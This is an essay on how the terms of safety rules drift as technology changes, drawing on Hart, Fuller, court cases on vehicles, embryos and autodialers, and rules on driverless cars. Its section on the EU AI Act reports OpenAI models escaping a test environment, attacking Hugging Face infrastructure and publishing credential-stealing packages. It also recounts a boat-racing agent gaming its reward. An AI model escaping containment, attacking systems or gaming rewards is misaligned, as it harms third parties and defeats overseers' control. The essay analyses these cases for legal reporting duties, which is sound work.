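# How the terms of safety rules change meaning when AI capabilities change

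## How can a rule change when its words do not?

Safety rules for machines depend on ordinary words. Weapons policies refer to operators and targets, traffic codes to drivers, and AI companies' rules for their own systems to agents, users and autonomy. The people who draft such rules choose the words with the machines of their day in mind, and the words often stay in force long after those machines are gone. When engineers then build something that can do what the drafters assumed only a person could do, the set of things the rule's terms cover changes, even though its text stays the same. This is reference drift, and it is easy to miss because nobody votes on it or publishes it, as a legislature would with an amendment.

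### One rule and four weapons

An army whose soldiers aim their guns by hand might adopt the rule "an operator must approve each target". No one there would think to ask for definitions, because when a gunner aims at a truck and fires, the operator is the gunner, the target is the truck, and approval is the decision to pull the trigger.

The army then buys guided missiles. An officer picks out a ship on a screen and launches, and a sensor in the missile's nose steers it towards whatever best matches the ship's profile. "Target" could now mean either the ship the officer chose or the object the sensor has locked on to. These are usually the same, but a decoy or a passing ferry can draw the missile towards something the officer has not approved.

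The next development is software that searches drone footage and radar tracks and lists suggested targets for a person to accept or reject. Approving a target now involves much less than it did. The gunner had to find a target, look at it and make up his mind before he could approve it. The person at the screen can approve forty an hour by pressing a key, having read little beyond the software's own summary, and still comply with the rule each time.

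Finally, the army puts an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using other software as it goes) in charge of a group of other agents. The subordinate agents find targets, the supervising agent accepts or rejects them, and a human commander sets the goal in the morning and reads a report at night. It is no longer clear who the "operator" is. If the supervising agent is the operator, the army complies with its rule even though no human looks at any target. If the commander is the operator, the army breaks the rule all day, because the commander approved a goal and some permitted kinds of target, but not "each" target. A lawyer could defend either reading, or argue that the system has no operator and that the rule does not apply to it.

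### Four mechanisms

Several different things went wrong in that sequence, and they call for different repairs. Four mechanisms are worth keeping apart:

- New objects fall under a term. A city bans vehicles from a park before anyone sells small drones, and its wardens now have drones to deal with.
- A proxy term, a word or number that serves as a convenient stand-in, comes apart from the rule's purpose. A key press stands in for human judgment until software lets people press the key without judging.
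- A presupposition fails: the rule assumes that something exists, and it no longer does. "The driver must stay sober" assumes that the car has a driver.
- Usage drifts, so that new readers take an old rule in a new sense. "A computer must check every figure" called for a clerk when "computer" was a job title, and a reader today would install a program.

In a silent revision, unlike in the four mechanisms above, someone changes the text, and the published account of the revision does not identify the change. For example, a company might replace "must" with "should" in its safety policy and mention only the new layout in its list of changes. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions, reveals a silent revision but not the four mechanisms, because they leave the text unchanged.

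### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long argued about how old words apply to new objects. Their standard example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the English legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Human invention keeps adding to these cases. Deduction cannot settle them, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word covers them.

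The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied with a case from the core, as Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). Suppose a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep out memorials. Fuller concluded, in Schauer's summary, that a rule's language could never by itself determine any legal outcome.

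The truck example bears on safety rules even if one doesn't go that far. Changes in a term's meaning are probably hardest to spot in its core cases, because people only notice the borderline ones. A warden who sees a drone hovering over the flower beds will ask whether it is a vehicle. But nobody asks whether pressing a key to approve a list of targets counts as approving, since it is a core instance of the term.

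### Proxies and misspecification

Fuller's example works because "vehicle" is a proxy term, perhaps for noise, fumes or danger to pedestrians. Schauer supplied terms for this in 1991, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), builds on them. A rule is overinclusive when it covers cases that don't matter to its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses cases that do. If the park ban is meant only to prevent diesel fumes, it is overinclusive because it also keeps out vehicles that don't burn diesel. If it is meant to keep out loud music, it is underinclusive because people can carry in loudspeakers without a vehicle.

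A rule that people can apply consistently will usually fit its purpose imperfectly. "Speed Limit 55" forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than "drive safely". Drafters who choose such a rule are guessing how often the proxy will diverge from the purpose. A capability jump, an advance that lets systems do what the drafters assumed they could not, makes that guess unreliable. The army's drafters could ignore operators who approve targets without looking at them, because there were hardly any when guns were aimed by hand.

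LawAI's article calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The term comes from technical AI safety research, which distinguishes three specifications of an AI system. The ideal specification is a hypothetical one that would produce exactly the system its creators want. The design specification is the one they actually use to build it. The revealed specification is the one that best describes how the finished system behaves. In the article's example, OpenAI researchers trained a program in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded the program for points, assuming that it would collect them by racing. It scored higher by driving in tight circles through the same power-ups and crashing into other boats, and it did not complete the course.

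The analogy carries over to law, and to the army's rule, as follows.

| | The boat race | A legal rule | "An operator must approve each target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Win the race | The purpose of the rule | A person judges every strike before it happens |
| Design specification | Collect as many points as possible | The legal text, with its proxy terms | The sentence itself |
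| Revealed specification | Circle, crash and never finish | The rule as people interpret and enforce it | Someone presses a key for each item on a list |

Misspecification is broader than drift because it includes rules that fitted badly from the start. Nevada's 2011 definition of "autonomous vehicle", for example, also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, which were already common when the legislature passed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is closer to drift. It barred the parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed missiles that would leave their orbital path before completing a circuit. It remains uncertain how common either failure is. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes misspecification as frequent based on a handful of case studies, and acknowledges that it does not compare them in depth with rules outside emerging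 technology.

The concept also fits poorly when a rule presupposes something that is not true of a new case. A bad proxy still classifies cases, though wrongly, whereas a rule about drivers cannot be applied to driverless cars until somebody decides who or what the driver is.

### Open texture

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the feature of language behind this difficulty and called it open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) formalize his idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that later grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back from the dead under conditions in which normal cats stay dead. Past use of the word "cat" does not settle whether such a creature is a new species or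 a cat with extraordinary properties.

Longer definitions help with vagueness but do not remove open texture. People who disagree about who counts as "tall" can settle the question by agreeing on a cutoff of 1.835 metres. Open texture remains because a definition closes only the gaps somebody has thought of, and the drafter does not know what kind of case will raise the next doubt.

Many philosophers exempt "natural kind" terms such as "gold" from open texture. They think these words pick out real divisions in nature, and that science will eventually settle any doubtful case. Waismann himself used gold as an example of open texture, imagining a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject the metaphysics behind the exemption. Either way, the exemption would be little help in writing safety rules, because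 scientists won't discover what an operator really is.

Shapiro and Roberts also connect open texture with failed presuppositions, using an example from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. The normal use of "mother" relied on the once-safe assumption that the woman who produced an ovum was also the woman who carried the child. When technology separates the two, it is fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother. "Operator" has much the same problem. The gunner found the target, judged it, fired at it and answered for the result. In the army's last system, those jobs are divided among several programs and at least one person, and the word's old use doesn't settle which of them is the operator.

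Speakers can decide whether the word covers the new cases, let it take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". In conversation this happens easily. With a binding rule, someone needs the authority to make that choice, and until they make it, each party can pick the sense that suits it.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) also argues against giving AI systems a fixed statement of human values, whether as written principles or as a learned record of preferences. He draws on Hume's gap between facts and values, Isaiah Berlin's claim that human values lack a common measure, and an "extended frame problem". The extended frame problem is that any fixed encoding of values will inevitably fit later contexts badly, because the system's own operation changes the world for which people wrote it. "Transparency", for instance, once meant explaining one's reasoning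 clearly. Once a model can produce clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing, clarity and faithfulness become separate concepts, which the old encoding does not distinguish. "Consent" also splits when users approve actions only because of a rapport that the system has cultivated. Spizzirri holds that collecting new preference data will not help, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

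The examples are good, but they don't justify the "must". They show that a value term can split into two meanings. People who notice the split can also name the two meanings, as Spizzirri does, and collect new data under the new names. He leaves room for this himself, since he blames closure, the moment when a specification stops updating, rather than specification itself.

### Whether the meaning changes at all

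Usage drift can happen without new technology, when people start using a word differently, and in AI some of these changes benefit the people who make them. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that terms such as "agent", "alignment" and "reasoning" carry both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday sense. In their account, researchers and companies benefit from the rich sense but retreat to the narrow one when challenged, a practice they call "glosslighting". For example, an agent in everyday speech deliberates, pursues aims and may bear moral responsibility, while in technical usage it is a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly in a loop with a reward signal.

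In their account, a double meaning can be "strategic" without a plot, because foreseeable effects and institutional incentives count regardless of what any individual speaker intends. Their examples from papers, company descriptions and headlines show that both senses are in use, but are weaker evidence of how much policymakers are misled. Even so, the double meaning is a problem for rules. A rule about "agents" covers nearly every program if the word has its technical sense, but a company can deny having built any if it has its everyday sense.

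Some philosophers would object to this description. On their view, the meaning of "vehicle" has not changed, drones either fall under it or do not, and only the application of the word has changed. Collins (2011) makes this case for legal texts in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*. He thinks both sides falsely assume that a change in how people use a word requires a change in what it means. He appeals to semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head. For example, people could refer to water long before they knew what it was made of.

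He also defends a bolder view, temporal externalism, on which later usage helps to fix what a word meant earlier. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells Henry Jackman's version of the classic case, which derives from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Mark Wilson. An isolated tribe uses the word "ave" for the birds on its island, the only flying things it has seen. Then an aircraft flies over and lands. Edwin, a member of the tribe, calls it an ave, decides that aves need not be alive after all, and takes himself to have meant "flying thing" all along. Suppose instead that Edwin first finds the same aircraft wrecked on the ground. He does not call it an ave (he may take it for an odd sort of house), and he takes himself to have meant "bird" all along. The stories differ only in how Edwin first encounters the aircraft, yet in neither does he think that his meaning has changed.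 People inside a practice may therefore fail to notice when the meanings of their own words drift.

Philosophers disagree about whether Edwin is right about himself. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* rejects temporal externalism because Edwin would need to have, in advance, a belief that allows for events he cannot foresee. In *Construction and continuity*, Jackman (2020) introduces a set of papers that make several other proposals, and reports no consensus among them. He also discusses Herman Cappelen's idea that a word's topic can stay the same while the set of things it applies to varies. Waismann would have declined the question. Shapiro and Roberts quote him as saying that to ask whether a word has changed in meaning "is to operate with too blurred an expression".

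To spot drift, somebody has to check which things a rule now covers, whether philosophers call the change one of meaning or of application. But the distinction matters a good deal for enforcement. If the rule's meaning is fixed and already includes a new machine, officials can enforce the old rule today, and people who ran the machine last year may have been breaking it. If past use leaves the case open, an official who applies the rule to the machine is making a new decision, and the people it affects can fairly ask where the authority came from and why they had no notice.

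A more awkward consequence of temporal externalism is that, if later usage settles what the drafters meant, organisations bound by a rule help determine its meaning whenever they describe their own systems. If an army called its supervising AI agent "the operator" for ten years, that usage would help make it true that the rule never required a human.

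## How do courts and regulators apply an old word to a new machine?

Judges have long had to decide whether old rules cover new things, and they have two main methods. One is to read a statute narrowly, giving its words their ordinary meaning to the people they bind and leaving any gap for the legislature to fill. The other is to read it purposively, choosing the interpretation that achieves what the legislature intended, as far as the words allow. Most judges do some of both, but they disagree about how much purpose should count when it supports a reading beyond the words' ordinary meaning.

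### An aeroplane, a music player and a text message

In 1919 the US Congress made it a federal crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. The law's definition of "motor vehicle" listed automobiles, trucks and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A man named McBoyle transported a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

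Writing for the Supreme Court in *McBoyle v. United States*, Holmes (1931) reversed the conviction. He accepted that "vehicle" could include something that moves through the air. But in everyday speech the word "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land", and everything Congress had listed by name ran on land. Holmes reasoned that the law should give people fair warning, in language they understand, of what it will punish, even if few criminals read the statute first. He refused to extend the Act on the speculation that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

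The case has less to do with new technology than it seems. Holmes noted that aeroplanes were already well known in 1919 and that nobody mentioned them in the debates. Silence about a familiar machine is some evidence that Congress did not mean to include it, but a judge can infer nothing from silence about a machine that nobody had invented yet.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of any "digital audio recording device" to pay royalties and to build in a system that limits copies of copies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that Congress assumed digital audio tape would become the standard home format. Instead, people began to keep music on their computers as MP3 files. When a company called Diamond sold the Rio, a cassette-sized player that loaded songs from a PC, the record companies sued.

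O'Scannlain (1999), writing for a federal appeals court in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, applied the Act's nested definitions and found that the Rio fell outside it. The Act covered only recording devices that copied a "digital musical recording", which it defined as a material object containing only sounds and whatever was incidental to them. The Rio copied from hard drives, which also hold word processors and databases, and Congress had expressly excluded objects that contain computer programs. The trial judge had rejected this reading because it would "effectively eviscerate" the statute by letting any manufacturer escape it by passing the music through a computer. The appeals court replied that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately.

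They also denied that they were defeating the Act's purpose. They thought its main purpose was to protect people's right to copy music for private use, and the Rio helped people do that. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts the case as a complete failure of purpose because it takes the Act's aim to be preventing serial copying. The Act was a compromise between record companies and hardware makers, and Senate reports on it support both aims, so an appeal to its purpose can help either side.

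A dispute over unwanted text messages depended on the grammar of a 1991 law, in which Congress restricted calls from automatic dialling systems. The law defined these as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and can then dial them. Facebook later started texting users when someone tried to log in to their accounts from a new device. According to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), Noah Duguid received these alerts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he could not make them stop.

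Facebook's system took numbers from a database and generated none. Duguid therefore needed the words about a number generator to apply only to "produce", so that equipment that stored and dialled numbers without generating them would also count. The Supreme Court held that the words applied to both "store" and "produce", according to Oyez, an archive of the Court's cases. The law firm Severson & Werson quotes the Court's statement that it "cannot rewrite the TCPA" (the Telephone Consumer Protection Act) "to update it for modern technology". *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law* (Romoser, 2021) reports that Justice Alito agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

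One argument for the Court's narrow reading is that every phone with a contacts list can store numbers and dial them, so on Duguid's reading the restrictions on autodialers might have reached almost anyone who owned one. But under the Court's reading, a company can avoid the restrictions by working from a list.

### Embryos made without fertilisation

The best-known purposive decision concerns cloning. In 1990 the UK Parliament regulated the creation of human embryos outside the body, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then developed cell nuclear replacement, in which they replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. This produces an embryo without fertilisation.

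The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, argued that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and at first it won. Crane (2001), in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, held that without fertilisation there was no "embryo" in the Act's sense. This is hard to fault as a reading of the words alone, but *Cell phoney*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, points out that it would have left the creation and use of cloned embryos unregulated.

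The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). It held that the words "where fertilisation is complete" specified when an embryo's protection begins and did not limit which embryos are protected. Parliament had set out to protect live human embryos outside the body, however they were made. Lord Bingham warned that a very literal approach pushes drafters to provide for every contingency and can frustrate Parliament's intent. He saw no conflict between the rule that words in a statute keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them and the rule that a statute is "always speaking", so that judges apply it to present conditions. His example was a judge who had counted a tape recording as a "document" because one of a document's main functions is to provide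 information.

The judges did not extend every clause to fit the new technology. The Act also barred any licence for "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo". Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that Parliament meant this to outlaw human cloning, but the technique that was later developed put the nucleus into an egg, so the ban did not literally cover it. The Alliance argued that nuclear replacement could not be licensed in any case, but lost on that point too. The technique fell outside the wording of both clauses, but the judges extended only the definition, so scientists could clone embryos under licence.

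Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know that they were possible. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objects that some forms of mammalian cloning were very well known in 1990. The ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus does suggest that Parliament had some kind of cloning in mind. If it also knew that embryos could exist without fertilisation, its definition begins to look like a choice, as the list of land vehicles did to Holmes.

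### The test for facts nobody foresaw

The Lords took their test from an earlier abortion case. Parliament had legalised abortion in 1967 when a pregnancy was "terminated by a registered medical practitioner". Doctors later adopted a method in which a nurse administered a drug over many hours, on the instructions of a doctor who might not be in the building. In 1981 the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the doctor was still the one terminating the pregnancy. Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later judges approved his account of how to decide such cases. *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2023) quotes it at length. His account runs roughly as follows.

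1. Start from the state of affairs that Parliament knew about, because it presumably aimed its policy at that.
2. Treat new facts as covered if they belong to "the same genus of facts", or if the statute has a clear purpose that only an extension can fulfil.
3. Be slower to extend a statute that Parliament designed to be restrictive, and much slower if the new thing is "different in kind or dimension" from the old.
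4. Do not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had thought of the case.

The last step keeps judges from using the test to make law. A judge may rely on a purpose found in the Act, but may not guess what Parliament would have decided about a question it never considered. Holmes set the same limit in McBoyle's case, so the two methods are more alike than their results suggest.

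The main difficulty is deciding what makes two things the same kind. The judges Hamblen and Burrows had to decide whether the digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun* were "newspapers", on which the UK charged no value added tax. The content was nearly the same as in print, and the publisher argued that the exemption's purpose, to promote literacy and informed debate, applied equally to both. The judges ruled that the digital editions were different in kind. In 1975, the date that mattered under EU law, a newspaper was a printed object that people could read without owning a device. They also found the purpose too broad to settle the question, since it would equally cover a rolling online news service, which people don't call a newspaper.

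The courts therefore treated the way an embryo came into being as incidental, but the material a newspaper came on as essential. Neither answer follows from a dictionary definition, but the type of statute explains much of the difference. EU law required judges to read tax exemptions strictly, whereas the 1990 Act was meant to bring a whole activity under control. Victorian judges made a similar distinction when bicycles appeared. They held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against furious driving, which protected the public, but not under a law that imposed a road toll.

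Lord Leggatt agreed with Hamblen and Burrows about the result, but doubted that "always speaking" is a useful principle. He distinguished four kinds of change. When ordinary usage shifts, judges should keep the old meaning. For example, a statute of 1487 called for a jury of "twelve sad men", and "sad" then meant sober and discreet. When a statute contains a value word such as "reasonable", "safe" or "cruelty", judges should apply today's standards. They should also apply today's science, so "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 can include psychiatric injury. The fourth kind, new technology, makes no difference to interpretation in his view. Whether a skateboard is a vehicle does not depend on whether a park banned vehicles before or after skateboards were invented.

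His argument rests on the philosophers' distinction between what a word means and what it applies to. Under the constitution, he argues, judges may apply an old meaning to new things, but only Parliament may give a word a new meaning. For people who draft safety rules, this means that a rule requiring "reasonable" supervision will adapt by itself as standards change, while a rule that names an "operator" will not. The drawback of the first rule is that nobody can be sure in advance what counts as reasonable.

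(The phrase "always speaking" has itself drifted. Lord Leggatt traces it to George Coode, a barrister who used it in 1845 to persuade drafters to write in the present tense.)

### Broad words can reach too far

Courts that stick to a rule's words can still apply it broadly. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Congressman Howard Coble, one of the Act's architects, said that its drafters had carefully written the clause to target "black boxes", physical gadgets like those people used to unscramble cable television. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the boxes never appeared. Pirates shared free software instead, and courts applied the ban to the programs and even to web links that led to them. Because earlier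 judges had held that computer code was protected expression, applying the ban to software led to a dispute about free speech, which the copyright holders won.

Read literally, the words "technology" and "service" easily cover software. The law's purpose could support either answer. If Congress wanted to stop piracy, the courts served it well, but they went much further than it intended if it wanted to stop trade in boxes with no legitimate use. The drafters had chosen broad words while picturing one kind of object, and they wrote nothing in the text to show which kind they had in mind.

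### Who should make the change?

The main argument for reading a rule narrowly is that people can then know in advance what it requires. This matters most when breaking the rule means prison. Narrow reading also leaves changes to legislators, whom voters can remove and who can weigh consequences that a judge in a single case cannot see. Taxing digital newspapers, for example, is a budgetary choice. Parliament eventually exempted them, except for publications made up mostly of advertising, video or audio, and a judge could hardly have created those exceptions.

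But that took until 2020, ten years after the first tablet edition of *The Times*. A newspaper tax can wait that long, but a gap in a safety rule may cause harm well before a legislature acts, and the people who benefit from the gap will lobby to keep it. The purposive judge's best argument is that doing nothing also changes the law. If Crane's ruling had stood, Parliament's scheme for regulating embryos outside the body would have covered less as laboratories changed their methods, without anyone voting for the change.

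The objection to reading a statute by its purpose is that judges choose the purpose. The music industry's case shows that a statute can have two purposes. In the cloning case, judges followed a purpose when reading one clause but kept to the literal words of another. Lord Wilberforce's four-step test restrains judges less than it seems to, since three colleagues outvoted him when he applied it in the nurses' case.

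Neither method works well for every kind of drift. Narrow reading works worst when a proxy stops serving its purpose, because the words still apply. A judge who looks only at the sentence "an operator must approve each target" would find that a person who presses a key forty times an hour complies. A purposive judge can insist that approval involves judgment, since the word can mean that. But even a purposive judge could not treat a stored list of phone numbers as a random number generator, because the words cannot carry that meaning.

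When something a rule presupposes stops being true, a narrow reader may have to conclude that the rule no longer applies to anything. Reading the rule by its purpose can save it, as it did with embryos, if the purpose shows which one thing the old word should now refer to, but it may not. If the army's rule exists so that someone answers for each strike, the commander who set the morning's goal could be the operator. But if it exists so that a person looks at each target before the army fires, the army has no operator. Courts have had to answer this kind of question about drivers and pilots.

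Fixed meaning handles usage drift best, as long as the reader knows that the usage has changed. An 1861 law made it an offence in England to set a "spring gun, mantrap, or other engine". In 1964 the English Court of Appeal freed a man who had wired a French window to give his wife an electric shock, because the judges took "engine" to mean a machine, as it does today. In 1861 it had meant any product of human ingenuity. Lord Leggatt considers the decision a mistake. It is an easy one to make, because readers who look for a word's ordinary meaning tend to choose the meaning they use themselves.

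Purposive reading also has a drawback when a set of rules uses one term in many places, because it can give the term a different scope in each, as it did with bicycles. This is tolerable between two Victorian statutes but more confusing within a single statute.

### What counts as a "serious incident"?

The EU's AI Act now raises this problem. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed the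 incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office.

It is less clear that the Act required the report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from 2026, traces the doubt to the definition of "serious incident". The term covers events that directly or indirectly lead to any of four things:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
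- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

A break-in at Hugging Face could plausibly count only as harm to property, but people appear to understand "property" in this context as physical objects, and the break-in didn't damage any.

The gap arose because legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they added a chapter on the underlying models and required reports of "serious incidents" without adapting that term's definition. The incident may also fall outside the Act, because the Act essentially applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. LawAI argues that the Act still applies because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI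 released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part. On this reading, a report would have to cover the internal model as well.

The Commission had already taken a position on the definition in its guidelines on the model rules, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents and give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. LawAI argues that "self" shows that a model can be the attacker as well as the victim. That is weak evidence, since a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment has not attacked anybody else's computers. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is better support because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly. OpenAI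 has signed the Code, but neither document binds a court.

LawAI wants the AI Office and the courts to interpret the definition in light of its purpose. The reporting duty exists so that regulators learn of dangers they could not otherwise see, and a reading that leaves out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The EU's Court of Justice already considers a provision's objectives and context alongside its wording. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also supports this approach, since it lists early warning as an objective of the parallel reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

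A judge in Holmes's tradition could reasonably reply that cyberattacks were at least as familiar to the EU's legislators as aeroplanes were to Congress in 1919. The legislators listed four kinds of harm and did not change the list when they later reopened the Act to add a chapter on models. LawAI's reading would also give "serious incident" a wider scope for models than for systems within the same statute. But the argument from fair warning is weaker here than it was for McBoyle, because a large AI company has lawyers, the regulator has published its interpretation, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

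The company that has to report an incident is also the first to interpret what the duty covers. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI speculates that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI says publicly that it is willing to share information voluntarily and wants common global standards for incident reports, but this doesn't show what it thinks the Act requires it to report. A dispute over whether an aeroplane is a "vehicle" reaches a judge because the police have found the aeroplane, but if a company reads "serious incident" narrowly and doesn't report one, the regulator may never learn that there was anything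 to dispute.

Widening the definition might not be enough either. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multi-agent AI incidents* argues that the draft guidance for high-risk systems assumes a single agent and a single failure with a simple chain of causes. Those assumptions don't fit an attack by 700 agents well.

LawAI recommends new wording for California's law on frontier AI. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so even a purposive reading can't cover a break-in that hurts nobody. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm follows. It prefers these to categories that depend on the developer's own estimate of risk, for much the same reason Holmes gave, that people should be able to tell when they have crossed the line. LawAI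 would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation. The legislature would then have openly delegated the power to update the rule, so judges would not need to do so by reinterpreting an old word, but officials would still have to notice when the wording had become inadequate.

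## Who is the driver, pilot or operator when software does the work?

Traffic and aviation rules assumed a human driver or pilot, so regulators could easily see that the wording was inadequate once the seat was empty. The rules also gave that person many duties besides moving the vehicle. A driver steers and brakes, but must also stay sober, stop after a crash, give their name to the others involved and pay the fine if the crash was their fault. Software that takes over the steering does not take on these other duties, so someone must decide who is responsible for them.

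When a safety rule depends on a role that no person fills any more, lawmakers can fix it in four ways. They can reinterpret the role so that the software fills it, drop the requirement that anyone fill it, split it into several new roles, or assign it to a company.

### A definition that caught ordinary cars

Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, AB 511, in 2011. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the law covered vehicles that use artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves "without the active intervention of a human operator". It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". That wording also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, in which a computer briefly takes control while the driver does nothing. The law would have effectively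 banned most new models, so the legislature repealed it and passed a replacement with a more detailed definition.

The drafters seem to have assumed that a car either has a driver or does not. Driver-assistance systems do part of the driver's job part of the time, so engineers grade automation in levels. Nevada could fix its law by rewriting only the definition, because every car the law had covered by mistake still had a driver.

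### Google's car and the missing foot

In November 2015 Google asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards specify what equipment a car must have, and many of them specify where it must go relative to the driver. They define the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". Google proposed three readings, and wanted different ones for different rules. "Driver" could have no meaning for such a car, so that rules about drivers would not apply. It could refer to the self-driving system. Or the "driver's position" could be the left front seat, whether or not the person in it could control the car.

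In its reply, NHTSA (2016) treated the self-driving system as the driver almost throughout. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called this interpretation significant, but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the federal standards (quoted in Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future*, 2016).

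Many of the standards are written for a driver with a body. One requires a car's brakes to work "by means of a foot control". Another requires that the driver be able to switch the headlamp beams with a movement of the "hand or foot". In 2016, NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver under both rules, but found that the car could not comply with either, because software has no hands or feet. A third rule requires "the service brake to be depressed" before the car can shift out of park. It doesn't specify what has to press the brake, so NHTSA thought that software could satisfy it in principle. The drafters of all three rules presumably pictured a human driver, but NHTSA's conclusions depended on whether the wording mentioned a hand or foot.

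Other rules still applied in principle, but NHTSA could not enforce them. Warning lights must be visible to the driver, and NHTSA was willing to interpret this as "visible" to the software, but it had no way to test this. US manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks them by testing, so the agency refused to treat the car as compliant until it had written a test. The rule on windscreen wipers relies on the position of the driver's seat and eyes, and NHTSA wondered whether a car that no human can drive needs wipers.

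NHTSA acknowledged that an interpretation cannot change a rule's clear language, and told Google that the foot and hand controls would need new rules or an exemption. It was less strict about its definition of "driver", which requires an occupant in a seat. Software is not an occupant, so on Lord Leggatt's distinction NHTSA arguably gave the word a new meaning, when it was entitled only to apply the old meaning to a new thing. But keeping to the definition would have been worse, because the car would have had no driver and Google could have argued that the rules on mirrors and warning lights no longer applied to it.

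NHTSA's letter to Google, which treated the self-driving system as the driver, did not change who was liable. The federal safety standards bind manufacturers, who must certify their cars whoever is driving, and NHTSA limited its reading to the design Google had described. The same reading would be of little use to a traffic court, because a program cannot pay a fine.

### Article 34 bis

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Its parties added Article 34 bis, which took effect in 2022, to cover driverless cars. Under the article, whose text is in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), the requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic and international technical regulations and with domestic law on how people may operate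 it. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets.

Article 34 bis conditionally abolishes the requirement for a driver but leaves the old sentence in the treaty. When the conditions are met, the car needs no driver, so nobody has to decide whether the software is one. The parties also avoided Nevada's mistake. The new definitions, which the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2021) reproduces, cover only systems that control a vehicle "on a sustained basis", so they exclude a system that brakes once in an emergency.

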